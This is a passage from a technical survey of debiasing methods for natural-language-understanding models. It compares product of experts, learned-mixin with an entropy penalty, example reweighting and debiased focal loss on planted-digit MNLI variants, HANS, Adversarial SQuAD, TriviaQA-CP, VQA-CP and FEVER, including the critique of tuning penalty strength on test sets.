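- **Dependent:** a second digit at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the first can be trusted. In 80% of pairs, the last digit is "0" and the first matches the label with 90% probability. In the other 20%, the last digit is "1" and the first is random.

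In Indicator and Excluder, the digit depends only on the label, so the independence assumption holds by construction. The assumption fails in Dependent because the last digit carries information about the first digit that the label does not carry.

The bias-only model predicts the label only from the first digit. Unlike the hypothesis-only model that He and colleagues used on SNLI, it can't learn anything useful for the task, so any failure comes from how a method combines it with the main model.

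The main model is a recurrent network similar to ESIM. Clark and colleagues tested it on two versions of an MNLI development set, one with digits that follow the training pattern and one with random digits. They also trained the network on data with random digits, to measure how well it could do with no cue to learn. A model that ignores the digits should get about the same score on both versions, so the difference between the two scores measures how much the model relies on the digits.

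The test set needs random digits because a test set without digits can hide a model's reliance on the planted cue. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020), models were trained on MNLI with a planted cue. When the share of training examples containing the cue rose from 60% to 90%, accuracy stayed at about 84% on the original test pairs but fell from 78.5% to 61.7% on pairs where the cue pointed away from the correct label.

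Newer models also learn planted cues. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to judge the sentiment of restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance were more positive, and tags in the prompt made this pattern easier to learn. The model lost accuracy on test data with the opposite pattern. Instructing the model in the training prompts to rely on the pattern, then omitting the instruction at test time, recovered most of the loss without a bias-only model.

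However, a planted digit is easier to remove than most natural cues. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a "!!" added to MNLI hypotheses, from features that the task needs but that do not determine the label on their own, such as negation.

### Accuracy with and without the cue

The table gives accuracy with random digits first, then accuracy with digits that follow the training pattern. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. The "+H" version of learned-mixin adds an entropy penalty.

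| Method | Indicator: random / biased | Excluder: random / biased | Dependent: random / biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.4% / 86.5% | 68.1% / 83.6% | 63.2% / 87.9% |
| Reweighting | 75.4% / 82.7% | 70.4% / 83.3% | 69.8% / 85.5% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% / 81.3% | 77.3% / 80.4% | 71.9% / 85.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% / 81.4% | 77.8% / 78.9% | 75.8% / 77.7% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 76.8% / 77.7% | 77.9% / 78.6% | 75.8% / 76.7% |
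| Trained on random digits | 78.9% / 78.9% | 78.9% / 78.9% | 78.9% / 78.9% |

With ordinary training, the model loses 10 to 16 points when the planted digit becomes random. All the debiasing methods recover part of this loss. As expected, they also score lower than ordinary training when the digits follow the training pattern.

On Indicator, the methods differ little with random digits. In theory, the product should remove the cue completely here, because the labels are balanced and independence holds. In practice, its scores with biased and random digits still differ by 5 points, compared with 17 for ordinary training. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) measures such gaps against the gap of a model that always follows the planted token. On Indicator, that model would score 80% with biased digits and 33% with random ones. By that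 standard, ordinary training leaves about 37% of the maximum reliance on the digit, and the product leaves about 11%.

Even the best method scores about 2 points below the model trained on random digits. Clark and colleagues, like He and colleagues, raise the possible reason that debiasing effectively leaves the main model with less training data. Clark and colleagues would prefer a method that makes the main model solve the cue-following examples in some other way, but they expect this would require control over how the model reaches its answers.

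### Why reweighting fails on Excluder

Reweighting gains 6 points on Indicator but only 2 on Excluder, where the product gains 9. The weights explain the difference.

On Excluder, the digit names a wrong label in 97% of the training pairs. A well-trained bias-only model therefore gives the named label a probability of 0.03 and each of the other two 0.485. When the digit names a wrong label, the correct label is one of those other two, so the pair's weight is 1 − 0.485, or about 0.52. The 3% of pairs where the digit names the correct label get a weight of 0.97. Each of these counts less than twice as much as any other pair, and together they make up only about 5.5% of the total weight, so the main model trains on nearly the same data as before.

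On Indicator, the same formula gives a weight of 0.2 to the 80% of pairs that follow the cue. If wrong digits are split evenly between the two wrong labels, it gives 0.9 to the other 20%. These exceptions then make up about 53% of the total weight, which weakens the cue considerably.

Clark and colleagues see this as a general weakness of reweighting, which needs at least a few examples free of the bias. But Excluder has nearly 12,000 exceptions, 3% of MNLI's training set. The problem is that the formula gives them too little extra weight. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, analyze a version that divides the loss by the bias-only probability of the correct label. On Excluder, this would give each exception about 16 times the weight of an ordinary pair, so the digit would no longer predict the label in the weighted data.

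The product does well on Excluder because it corrects each label's score separately. If the digit rules out neutral, the bias-only model already gives neutral a low probability, so the main model gains little by learning to do the same. The main model still needs the sentences to choose between entailment and contradiction.

### Why the product over-corrects on Dependent

On Dependent, the product reaches only 71.9% with random digits, and its two scores differ by 13 points. Clark and colleagues examined the pairs ending in "1", where the first digit is random, and found that the main model gave the label indicated by that digit an average probability of 22.5%. An unbiased model would give it about 33%, since a random digit indicates each label equally often. The main model had therefore learned to treat the digit as evidence against the label it indicates.

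This happens because the main model's input includes the last digit and the bias-only model's doesn't. Over the whole training set, the first digit indicates the correct label about 79% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × ⅓), so the bias-only model gives the indicated label a probability of 0.79 on every pair. The table shows what the main model must then predict for the product to be right, in the simplified case where the sentences give no information about the label.

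| Last digit | How often the first digit is right | Bias-only probability for the named label | Main model's probability needed to fit the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.79 | 0.06 |

When the last digit is "1", the bias-only model is far too confident in the named label, and the main model has to give that label a much lower probability to compensate. This makes the combined prediction correct during training. At test time the bias-only model is removed, but the main model still lowers the probability of the named label. The measured 22.5% is much less extreme than 6%, probably because the sentences usually give strong evidence about the label, so the correction changes the answer only when the main model is unsure.

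The first row suggests the opposite error, which Clark and colleagues do not discuss. When the last digit is "0", the bias-only model is not confident enough, and the main model learns to add some support for the named label. This would help explain why the product scores 85.0% with biased digits, only 3 points below ordinary training.

Improving the bias-only model would not solve this problem unless the model also received the last digit, because its estimate of 0.79 is already the best possible from the first digit alone.

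### The learned-mixin gate

Learned-mixin lets the main model reduce or increase the bias-only model's influence directly. With B and M for the probabilities from the bias-only and main models, the combined prediction is

C = softmax(log M + g(x) · log B),

which is the same as multiplying M(k) by B(k) raised to the power g(x), for each label k, and rescaling. The number g(x) is the gate. The main model computes it for each example as

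g(x) = softplus(w · h), where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ).

Here h is the main model's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its label scores, and w is a list of weights learned with the rest of the model. Softplus keeps the gate positive. If the gate were negative, the bias-only model's most likely label would count as the least likely one in the combined prediction.

A gate of 1 gives the plain product, while a gate of 0 makes the bias-only part uniform, which gives ordinary training. Values above 1 make the bias-only model's predictions more extreme. For example, on Dependent, the bias-only model gives the named label a probability of 0.79, which a gate of 0 changes to 0.33 and a gate of 2 raises to about 0.96. The gate and the bias-only model are both discarded at test time.

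The gate learned to follow the last digit. Its average value was 0.00 (± 0.0001) when the first digit was random and 1.91 (± 0.285) when it was reliable. Because the gate switched off the bias-only model on the unreliable pairs, the main model had no bias to cancel there, and it gave the named label an average probability of 34.5%, close to the unbiased 33%. Accuracy with random digits was 75.8%, up from 71.9% with the product, and the gap between the two scores shrank from 13 points to 2.

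The gate should exceed 1 on the reliable pairs, because the bias-only model's 0.79 is lower than the 0.90 rate at which the digit is right on those pairs. A gate of about 1.45 would raise 0.79 to 0.90. The learned gate is higher than that, so it is not an exact measure of how reliable the digit is.

### How the gate can collapse

The gate also lets the main model avoid debiasing. The model can learn the cue itself, as in ordinary training, and set the gate to 0 on every example. Clark and colleagues found that this did not happen on the planted cues, but it did on their question-answering datasets, where the average gate fell close to zero.

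The loss does not prevent this. Xiong and colleagues show that, for the plain product, the best main model is proportional to p(y | x) / B(y). This equals p(y | r), the unbiased prediction, if the bias-only model is accurate, independence holds, and the labels are balanced. They note that learned-mixin loses this guarantee because its gate is trainable. For any value of the gate, a main model proportional to p(y | x) / B(y)^g(x) gives the same combined prediction, and therefore the same loss. These solutions include a gate of 1 with an unbiased main model and a gate of 0 with a fully biased one.

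The same reasoning applies to Dependent. The over-corrected model with a gate of 1 fits the training data as well as the better solution that learned-mixin found. Training may have reached the better solution because a single gate value is easier to learn than a separate correction for each digit and label, but the objective does not require that solution.

### The entropy penalty

To make a gate of 0 expensive, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

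R = λ · H(softmax(g(x) · log B)).

H is entropy, −Σ z(k) · log z(k), which measures how evenly probability is spread over the labels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the gate is 0, the bias-only part is uniform and has its maximum entropy, about 1.10 for three labels. On Dependent, a gate of 1 lowers the entropy to about 0.67, and a gate of 1.91 to about 0.20. The penalty therefore favors larger gates, so training no longer pushes the main model to learn the cue.

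However, the penalty rewards a large gate value even when the cue is unreliable. If λ is too high, the gate will stay open on pairs where it should close, and the main model will have to cancel the bias-only model's predictions, as it does with the plain product. The penalty also has no effect when the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, because the entropy is then the same for every gate value.

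On the planted cues, λ was small, at 0.01 for Indicator and 0.005 for the other two. Clark and colleagues conclude that the penalty is unnecessary on Dependent, where the gate doesn't collapse. Consistent with this, the penalty raises accuracy with random digits by less than 0.1 points there. On Indicator, it raises that accuracy by only 0.5 points but lowers accuracy with biased digits from 81.4% to 77.7%. The gap between the two scores shrinks from 5 points to 1, so the penalty removes most of the reliance on the digit that remained with the gate alone.

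λ is hard to choose in practice because the right value depends on how the model performs when the cue fails, and the method is meant for people who have no data to measure that. Clark and colleagues followed earlier work in choosing it on the out-of-distribution test sets themselves, which they call an important caveat. This has little effect on the planted-cue results, since learned-mixin without the penalty does nearly as well with random digits. The caveat matters more on datasets where the gate collapses and most of the gain depends on the penalty.

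## Product of experts and learned-mixin on word overlap and question answering

Clark and colleagues also tested product of experts and learned-mixin on four datasets with natural cues: one for inference, two for reading comprehension and one for questions about images. Product of experts improved results on all four, but only slightly on the image dataset. Learned-mixin gave little improvement on most of them until the entropy penalty stopped its gate from closing, and they chose the strength of that penalty using the test data.

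### Word overlap in HANS

The bias-only model for HANS is a linear classifier with five inputs. Three describe word overlap: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words appear in the premise, and what share of them do. The other two use word vectors, which place words of similar meaning close together. They are the average and the largest distance between a word and its nearest match in the other sentence.

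These features can help separate entailment from the other labels, but not neutral from contradiction, so Clark and colleagues made the classifier give neutral and contradiction equal probability. They also weighted its training data so that entailments counted as much as the other two labels together. The weighting has a side effect they do not discuss. When the features carry no information, the classifier gives entailment a probability of 0.50 and the other labels 0.25 each, although each label makes up about a third of MNLI. For the product to give each label a third, the main model has to give entailment only 0.20, so it underestimates the probability of entailment when used alone.

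The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI, averaged over eight runs, with the standard deviation and the range for HANS.

| Method | HANS | Lowest and highest run | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.4% (± 2.4) | 58.0% to 66.0% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% (± 3.5) | 62.5% to 74.5% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% (± 3.7) | 60.6% to 71.5% | 83.0% |
| Learned-mixin | 64.0% (± 3.0) | 57.5% to 68.0% | 84.3% |
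| Learned-mixin +H | 66.2% (± 2.6) | 60.6% to 68.6% | 84.0% |

Reweighting has the highest average, but runs of the same method differ by more than 10 points, so its small lead over the product doesn't mean much. The 1.6-point gain from learned-mixin without the penalty is also well within that variation. Clark and colleagues suspect that the more complicated methods add to BERT's instability. *Mind the Trade-off* repeated the comparison and found a similar order, with 69.2% for the product and 64.9% for learned-mixin at its default penalty.

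Because HANS is half entailments and half non-entailments, a model can raise its average by answering "entailment" less often. Clark and colleagues also report accuracy for each label within each template type, so readers can check for this. The last three columns below average the two labels within each template type.

| Method | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Shared words only | Unbroken stretch | Complete clause |
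|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.4% | 26.4% | 72.7% | 53.7% | 60.8% |
| Reweighting | 77.7% | 60.6% | 72.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| Product of experts | 64.7% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 66.2% | 70.1% |
| Learned-mixin | 98.1% | 29.9% | 75.5% | 53.9% | 62.6% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 96.1% | 36.2% | 78.5% | 55.7% | 64.2% |

The product of experts gained 45 points on non-entailed pairs and lost 34 on entailed ones. It did worse overall than ordinary training on the templates where the hypothesis merely reuses the premise's words. Its gains came from the two harder types, where BERT had answered "entailment" almost every time. The penalized learned-mixin, by contrast, did best on the easier templates and kept nearly all of BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs, but it hardly improved on hypotheses that are an unbroken stretch of the premise.

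Clark and colleagues also trained the recurrent network from the planted-cue experiments. With the product of experts, its accuracy on HANS rose only from 50.6% to 53.7%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 78.7% to 76.6%. Debiasing made the network answer "entailment" less often but did little to help it distinguish entailed pairs from the others. It still answered "entailment" for 75% of the entailed pairs and 68% of the rest.

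### Distractor sentences in SQuAD

SQuAD is a reading-comprehension dataset in which a model answers a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Models trained on it tend to choose an answer from a sentence that shares many words with the question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) built a test set, Adversarial SQuAD, to exploit this tendency. They altered names, numbers and other words in each question, combined the result with a made-up answer to form a statement, and had crowd workers correct the grammar. They then added the statement to the end of the paragraph.

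In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gives the answer, John Elway. A model answered correctly at first, but changed its answer to Jeff Dean after the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

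AddSent tries up to five distractors per question and keeps the one that lowers the model's score the most, while AddOneSent picks one at random. Human F1 fell by only 3.4 points on AddOneSent.

Clark and colleagues' bias-only model scores each sentence by its TF-IDF similarity to the question, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. Every word in a sentence gets the same score, so the model can favor a sentence but can't locate an answer within it. A filtered version ignores pronouns and numbers, because the distractors never contain any from the question. The main model is an updated BiDAF, a recurrent network older than BERT. The table gives F1 scores.

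| Method | AddSent, filtered | AddOneSent, filtered | Ordinary SQuAD, filtered | AddSent, unfiltered | Ordinary SQuAD, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Reweighting | 41.6 | 53.1 | 80.6 | 42.7 | 80.5 |
| Product of experts | 47.2 | 57.7 | 78.6 | 44.4 | 78.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 42.3 | 53.5 | 80.4 | 42.0 | 80.5 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 51.8 | 60.7 | 75.9 | 48.3 | 74.1 |

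With the filtered bias-only model, the penalized learned-mixin gained 9.3 points on AddSent and lost 4.7 on ordinary SQuAD. Without the filter, it gained 5.8 and lost 6.5. The product of experts gained 4.6 points on AddSent with the filter and 1.9 without it. The filter relies on a detail of how Jia and Liang wrote their distractors, which someone preparing for an unknown failure would not know. The unfiltered scores therefore better indicate how much general knowledge of the word-overlap habit can help.

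### The gate closes

Without the penalty, learned-mixin scored almost the same as ordinary training on both kinds of SQuAD data. On AddSent with the filtered bias-only model, its gate averaged 0.13. If the bias-only model makes a word in one sentence twice as likely to start the answer as a word in another, raising that ratio to the power 0.13 reduces it to about 1.09 to 1, so the main model can still learn the overlap cue.

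With the penalty, the gate averaged 5.16, which turns the same 2 to 1 ratio into about 36 to 1. Clark and colleagues attribute such high values to the weakness of the bias-only model. That model gives every word in a sentence the same score, so the main model can still choose among those words however large the gate becomes. They selected a penalty strength of 2.0, which is 200 to 400 times the values they used for the planted cues.

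This weakness may also explain why the gate closes when no penalty is applied. BiDAF reads the whole question and paragraph, so it can learn better word matching than a score per sentence provides, and the bias-only model then adds little to the combined prediction. By contrast, the digit in the planted-cue data was a strong, simple signal that the bias-only model captured exactly.

### Held-out question types in TriviaQA

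For a second reading-comprehension test, Clark and colleagues made TriviaQA-CP (short for "changing priors") from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with passages that contain the answers. They used a classifier that was about 95% accurate to sort the questions into those about people, those about locations and the rest. In one version, they removed the location questions from the training set and tested only on location questions. In the other, they did the same with questions about people. A model trained without location questions can learn that place names are rarely the answer, which is wrong for every question in the location test.

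The bias-only model receives only the entity tags in the passage, which mark words as part of the name of a person, place or organization. Words without a tag get the average score of the tagged ones, so the model can score some kinds of entities higher than others but does not, on average, score names higher than other words. The table gives the percentage of answers that match exactly.

| Method | Held-out location questions | Ordinary test | Held-out person questions | Ordinary test |
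|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.2% | 59.3% | 39.7% | 55.3% |
| Reweighting | 40.1% | 59.2% | 40.0% | 55.4% |
| Product of experts | 44.4% | 60.0% | 40.6% | 55.2% |
| Learned-mixin | 41.2% | 61.6% | 41.3% | 56.1% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 47.8% | 57.7% | 44.4% | 54.8% |

The penalized learned-mixin gained 6.5 points on location questions but lost 1.5 on the ordinary test, and gained 4.7 points on person questions but lost 0.4. These drops are much smaller than on SQuAD. The gate again closed without the penalty, averaging 0.25 on the location data, compared with 5.01 when the penalty was used. Clark and colleagues suggest that the gains on person questions are smaller because BiDAF has trouble distinguishing people from organizations and groups, so it never learns a strong tendency to avoid people's names.

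### Visual question answering

The gate helped most on VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images. The most common answer to each type of question differs between training and test. For questions beginning "What sport", it is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The bias-only model receives only the question type, one of 65 categories based on the opening words. Ordinary training scored 39.2%, the product 39.9% and reweighting 40.1%, while learned-mixin reached 48.7% without a penalty and 52.1% with one. The gate did not collapse here, and its value correlated with the bias-only model's expected accuracy (rank correlation 0.77). For questions beginning "Is this a", the bias-only model's top answer is "no". The gate was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where "no" was correct, and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", which neither "yes" nor "no" can answer.

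### Choosing the penalty on the test set

Clark and colleagues chose the penalty strength, λ, on the test sets because none of the four datasets had a development set with a similar change in the cue. They followed Grand and Belinkov's *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (2019), which had the same problem with a different debiasing method on VQA-CP. Grand and Belinkov used held-out training data to decide when to stop training, but found that they could not use it to choose the debiasing strength, because the settings that do best on such data tend to debias too little.

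The same would happen with learned-mixin. On SQuAD, it scores higher on ordinary development data with no penalty (80.4 F1) than with a penalty of 2.0 (75.9), but without the penalty it gains nothing on AddSent. The next table separates the gains that depend on a tuned λ from those that do not. Each figure is the change from ordinary training on the out-of-distribution test, in percentage points, or in F1 points for SQuAD.

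| Test set | Product, no λ | Learned-mixin, no λ | Learned-mixin +H | Chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, BERT | +5.5 | +1.6 | +3.8 | 0.03 |
| AddSent, filtered | +4.6 | −0.3 | +9.3 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA-CP, location | +3.2 | −0.1 | +6.5 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA-CP, person | +0.9 | +1.6 | +4.7 | 0.2 |
| VQA-CP | +0.8 | +9.5 | +12.9 | 0.36 |

On AddSent and the location questions, learned-mixin's whole gain depends on the penalty, while on VQA-CP about three quarters of the gain remains without it. The chosen values of λ differ by a factor of almost 70, so a value tuned on one dataset is hard to reuse on another. The plain product has no such setting and still improves results on every test set, so it is the safer choice when there are no examples of the failure to tune on.

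Tuning on a test set can inflate a score because the chosen setting happens to suit those particular examples, or because it suits the way their distribution differs from that of the training data. Clark and colleagues reduced the first risk in their 2020 follow-up by setting aside 40,000 VQA-CP test questions for tuning. With λ at 0.24 and a stronger main model, the penalized learned-mixin raised accuracy on the remaining test questions from 57.7% to 70.3%. This gain was about as large as before, so probably little of it came from a chance fit to individual test questions. However, accuracy on data held out from training fell from 77.0% to 70.8%. The same procedure raised accuracy on the hard subset of MNLI from 75.6% to 79.8% but lowered it on ordinary MNLI data from 84.3% to 76.9%.

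Using separate questions for tuning does not remove the second risk, because they come from the same altered distribution as the test. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues argue that such a test is meant to simulate facing an unknown distribution, so choosing settings on that distribution defeats the test's purpose. The risk is greater than with an ordinary test set because the best settings for the altered data may be far from the best for the training data.

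VQA-CP is especially easy to exploit because its training and test answers are roughly inverted. If "yes" is the common answer to a type of question in training, "no" tends to be common in the test set. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the image and guesses at random, favoring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on questions with numerical answers, beating every published method they compared it with.

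Learned-mixin made most of its gains on these kinds of question. According to results in Clark and colleagues' code repository, *bottom up attention vqa*, it raised yes/no accuracy from 42.1% to 72.8%, and adding the penalty then raised accuracy on number questions from 14.6% to 31.1%. On all other questions, accuracy was 45.3% with ordinary training, 45.6% with learned-mixin and 47.0% with the penalty added. These figures give little clear evidence that the model reads images better, though they do not prove that it simply inverts the training answers. Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods on the other questions alone, and measuring ordinary accuracy on held-out training data without retraining the model.

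Dancette and colleagues tested the penalized method without an inverted test set in *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021). They trained on the ordinary VQA data, searched it for simple rules linking words and objects to answers, and collected 63,298 validation questions on which every applicable rule fails. The penalized learned-mixin gained 0.35 points on those questions and lost 2.4 points overall. Part of the shortfall comes from the choice of bias-only model, which receives the question type and so cannot capture the many rules that combine words with objects in the image.

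In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) reimplemented the penalized learned-mixin for reading comprehension, using BERT on SQuAD. Their best λ was 0.4 instead of 2.0. They chose the settings while correcting for one cue, the distance between the question's words and the answer, and then applied them to five others. Average F1 on three other question-answering datasets fell by 1.3 points for the cue used in tuning and by 3.6 to 8.2 points for the rest. Those datasets may share some of SQuAD's cues, so a model can lose points by no longer using a cue that still works on them. Even so, the results show that settings chosen for one cue may work poorly for another.

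Researchers kept tuning on test data because HANS still had no development set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues objected to this but also tuned a setting of their own method on HANS, to make the comparison with learned-mixin fair. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) also selected its models on HANS and gave the same reason.

### Examples that drop out of training

The HANS results are consistent with Clark and colleagues' worry that debiasing leaves the main model with less training data. MNLI pairs with complete word overlap are mostly entailments. The overlap classifier classifies these correctly, so the product of experts largely removes them from training. BERT's accuracy on entailed HANS pairs fell from 98% to 65% with the product of experts and to 78% with reweighting, which also reduces the influence of such examples. But over-correction could produce the same pattern.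 If BERT learned to treat overlap as evidence against entailment, as the recurrent network did with the planted digit, it would also reject many true entailments. The cause would then be errors in the bias-only model's probabilities, and more training data would not help.

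## Example reweighting and debiased focal loss in fact verification and inference

Example reweighting multiplies the loss on each training example by a weight that is small when a known cue is enough to predict the label. It is simpler than product of experts because it does not combine the main model's predictions with the biased model's. Clark and colleagues used it only as a baseline, yet it had the highest average score of their methods on HANS. A version for fact verification, published the same year, works without a bias-only model.

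### Balancing the phrases in FEVER claims

Schuster and colleagues computed their weights from the phrases in FEVER's claims. Annotators had written the false claims by altering true ones, often with a negation, so certain phrases give the label away. To find them, Schuster and colleagues ranked phrases by local mutual information,

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) ),

where w is a phrase and l a label. The first factor favors phrases that are common with that label, and the second favors phrases that make the label more likely than usual. Ranking by p(l | w) alone would put rare phrases at the top, since a phrase that occurs only once always has a probability of 1 for its label. The top phrases for "refutes" include "did not", "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to". In the training data, 90% of the occurrences of "yet to" are in refuted claims, although only about 20% of all training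 claims have that label.

Each training example i then receives an extra weight α(i) that cannot be negative, for a total weight of 1 + α(i). The bias of phrase j towards label c is that label's share of the weighted examples that contain the phrase:

b(j, c) = Σ (1 + α(i)) over examples with phrase j and label c / Σ (1 + α(i)) over all examples with phrase j.

The optimization picks the extra weights that minimize

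Σⱼ max_c b(j, c) + λ‖α‖₂.

With three labels, the largest share for a phrase is at least 1/3, and equals 1/3 only when the labels are evenly balanced. The second term keeps the extra weights small. The method chooses these weights before training the main model. Training then minimizes the sum of each example's ordinary loss multiplied by (1 + α(i)).

Suppose a phrase occurs in 100 claims, 83 of which are refuted. To bring the refuted share down to a third, the other 17 claims must together weigh twice as much as the 83, so each must weigh about 9.8 times as much as a refuted claim. Real claims contain many phrases but get only one weight each, so reweighting can balance the phrases only approximately. It lowered the refuted share for "did not" from 0.83 to 0.35, and the other nine phrases at the top of the list ended between 0.30 and 0.35.

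With these weights, BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on FEVER-Symmetric but fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on ordinary FEVER data. ESIM, the older network, gained 3.4 points on the symmetric data and lost 4.8 on the ordinary data. Because the test set is small, results can vary between runs, so Schuster, Shah and colleagues later repeated the BERT experiment with five random seeds and posted the averages with their code. Accuracy on the symmetric pairs rose from 57.5% (± 1.6) to 61.6% (± 1.2), and ordinary accuracy hardly changed (85.85% and 85.95%). Ordinary accuracy may have held up because balancing every phrase also evens out the labels. In the training data, 55% of claims are "supports", whereas the development set has equal numbers of each label.

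Ordinary FEVER accuracy is a weak measure of verification. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), the pretrained model RoBERTa reached 79.1% accuracy on supported and refuted claims without evidence, and 92.2% with it.

Balancing phrases in the data does not guarantee that a model stops using them. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, applied a similar optimization to thousands of single words in SNLI and two other datasets. A large RoBERTa model was still more accurate on test examples where a word appears with its usual label than on examples where it doesn't, though the gap shrank somewhat.

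They suggest two reasons. First, the exceptions lack variety. In SNLI's training data, 2,368 pairs with the word "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not. For each label to get a third of the weight, each of the 13 would have to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction, and the model would still have only 13 examples to learn from. Second, balancing single words strengthened the link between some two-word phrases and the labels, so a model could recover the old cue from the phrases.

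### Weights from a bias-only model

A bias-only model that receives the whole claim or hypothesis condenses all its phrases into one probability per label, so researchers don't have to list the phrases. Clark and colleagues weight each example by one minus the probability that this model gives the correct label. In the notation used for the product, the loss on an example is

L = −(1 − B(y)) · log M(y).

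Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues add an exponent, γ:

L = −(1 − B(y))^γ · log M(y).

Debiased focal loss is named after the focal loss that Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images. The original loss weights each example by (1 − M(y))^γ, which reduces the weight of examples that a single classifier already gets right. The debiased version reduces the weight of examples that can be solved from the cue alone, whether or not the main model has learned them.

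When γ is 0, every weight is 1, as in ordinary training. When γ is 1, the loss is the same as Clark and colleagues'. Larger values reduce the weights further, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use 2 by default.

In the running example, the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90. If contradiction is correct, the weight is 0.10 at γ = 1 and 0.01 at γ = 2, so the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.051 and then to 0.0051. If entailment is correct, the example keeps nearly all its weight.

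The last row of the table applies these weights to the 100 hypotheses containing "no" from the earlier calculation (90 contradictions, 5 entailments and 5 neutral).

| | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight if contradiction is correct | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Weight if entailment is correct | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Contradictions' share of the total weight | 90% | 49% | 9% | 1% |

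The word "no" would be uninformative if contradictions made up 33% of the weighted examples containing it. At γ = 1, the word still predicts contradiction, though much less strongly than before. At γ = 2, it predicts against contradiction, so a main model trained on the weighted data could learn the reverse of the original cue. This cue becomes uninformative at about γ = 1.3, and a weaker one that is right 60% of the time does so at about 1.6, so no single value of γ balances all the cues in a dataset.

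Product of experts does not have this problem here. Reweighting can also balance the classes exactly if it divides each example's loss by B(y), the version that Xiong and colleagues analyze. The 90 contradictions then have a total weight of 90/0.90 = 100, and the 5 entailments and the 5 neutral pairs each total 5/0.05 = 100. But the weights become very large when B(y) is close to zero, as it may be for a mislabeled pair.

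### How reweighting differs from the product

In reweighting, the weight of an example depends only on the bias-only model. The push on the main model's score for label k is

gradient on v(k) = (1 − B(y))^γ · (t(k) − M(k)),

where t(k) is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. This is the ordinary gradient times a number that stays the same however well or badly the main model is doing on the example. The product replaces M(k) with the combined prediction C(k), so the amount by which it shrinks the gradient depends on both models.

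The next table shows how strongly training pushes up the contradiction score when contradiction is the correct label and the bias-only model gives it a probability of 0.90. The main model splits its remaining probability evenly between the other labels.

| Main model's probability of contradiction | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Reweighting, γ = 1 | Reweighting, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
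| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.036 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

At 0.60, the product and reweighting with γ = 1 have almost the same effect. At 0.10, where the main model is badly wrong, the product keeps 37% of the ordinary push, while reweighting keeps 10% or 1%, depending on γ. A pair that follows the cue can therefore still correct a serious mistake by the main model under the product, whereas reweighting gives such a pair little weight as long as the bias-only model solves it.

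Reweighting also ignores how the bias-only model divides its probability among the wrong labels, which the product takes into account.

### Training both models at once

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models in a single run, which they consider more convenient than training the bias-only model first. At each step, the bias-only model predicts from the cue and the main model predicts from the full input. The bias-only model's ordinary loss updates that model, and the debiased loss updates the main model.

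The two models may share an encoder, the part of the network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. If they do, the bias-only loss must not update the encoder. Training the encoder to reduce this loss would make words such as "nobody" easier to use for predicting the label, and the main model would receive the same numbers.

The debiased loss shouldn't update the bias-only model either, because the quickest way to reduce −(1 − B(y))^γ · log M(y) would be to raise B(y) towards 1 on every example. That would shrink the weights towards zero without teaching the main model anything.

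*BLIND* (2022) applies debiased focal loss to social bias. It trains a main model and a second model together, but similarly separates them by letting only the main model's loss update the encoder. The second model learns a separate task that indicates which examples are biased, rather than predicting the main task's labels from a cue.

Joint training may be weak at the start because the bias-only model is still untrained. It gives each label a probability of about 1/3, so with γ = 2 every example has a weight of about 0.44, and the main model begins with ordinary training at a lower learning rate. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, BERT came to rely on a planted cue in fewer than 10,000 training steps, so the main model may pick up some of the bias before the weights separate. There is little sign of lasting damage on HANS, where joint training did about as well as Clark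 and colleagues' two-stage version.

### Results on FEVER-Symmetric

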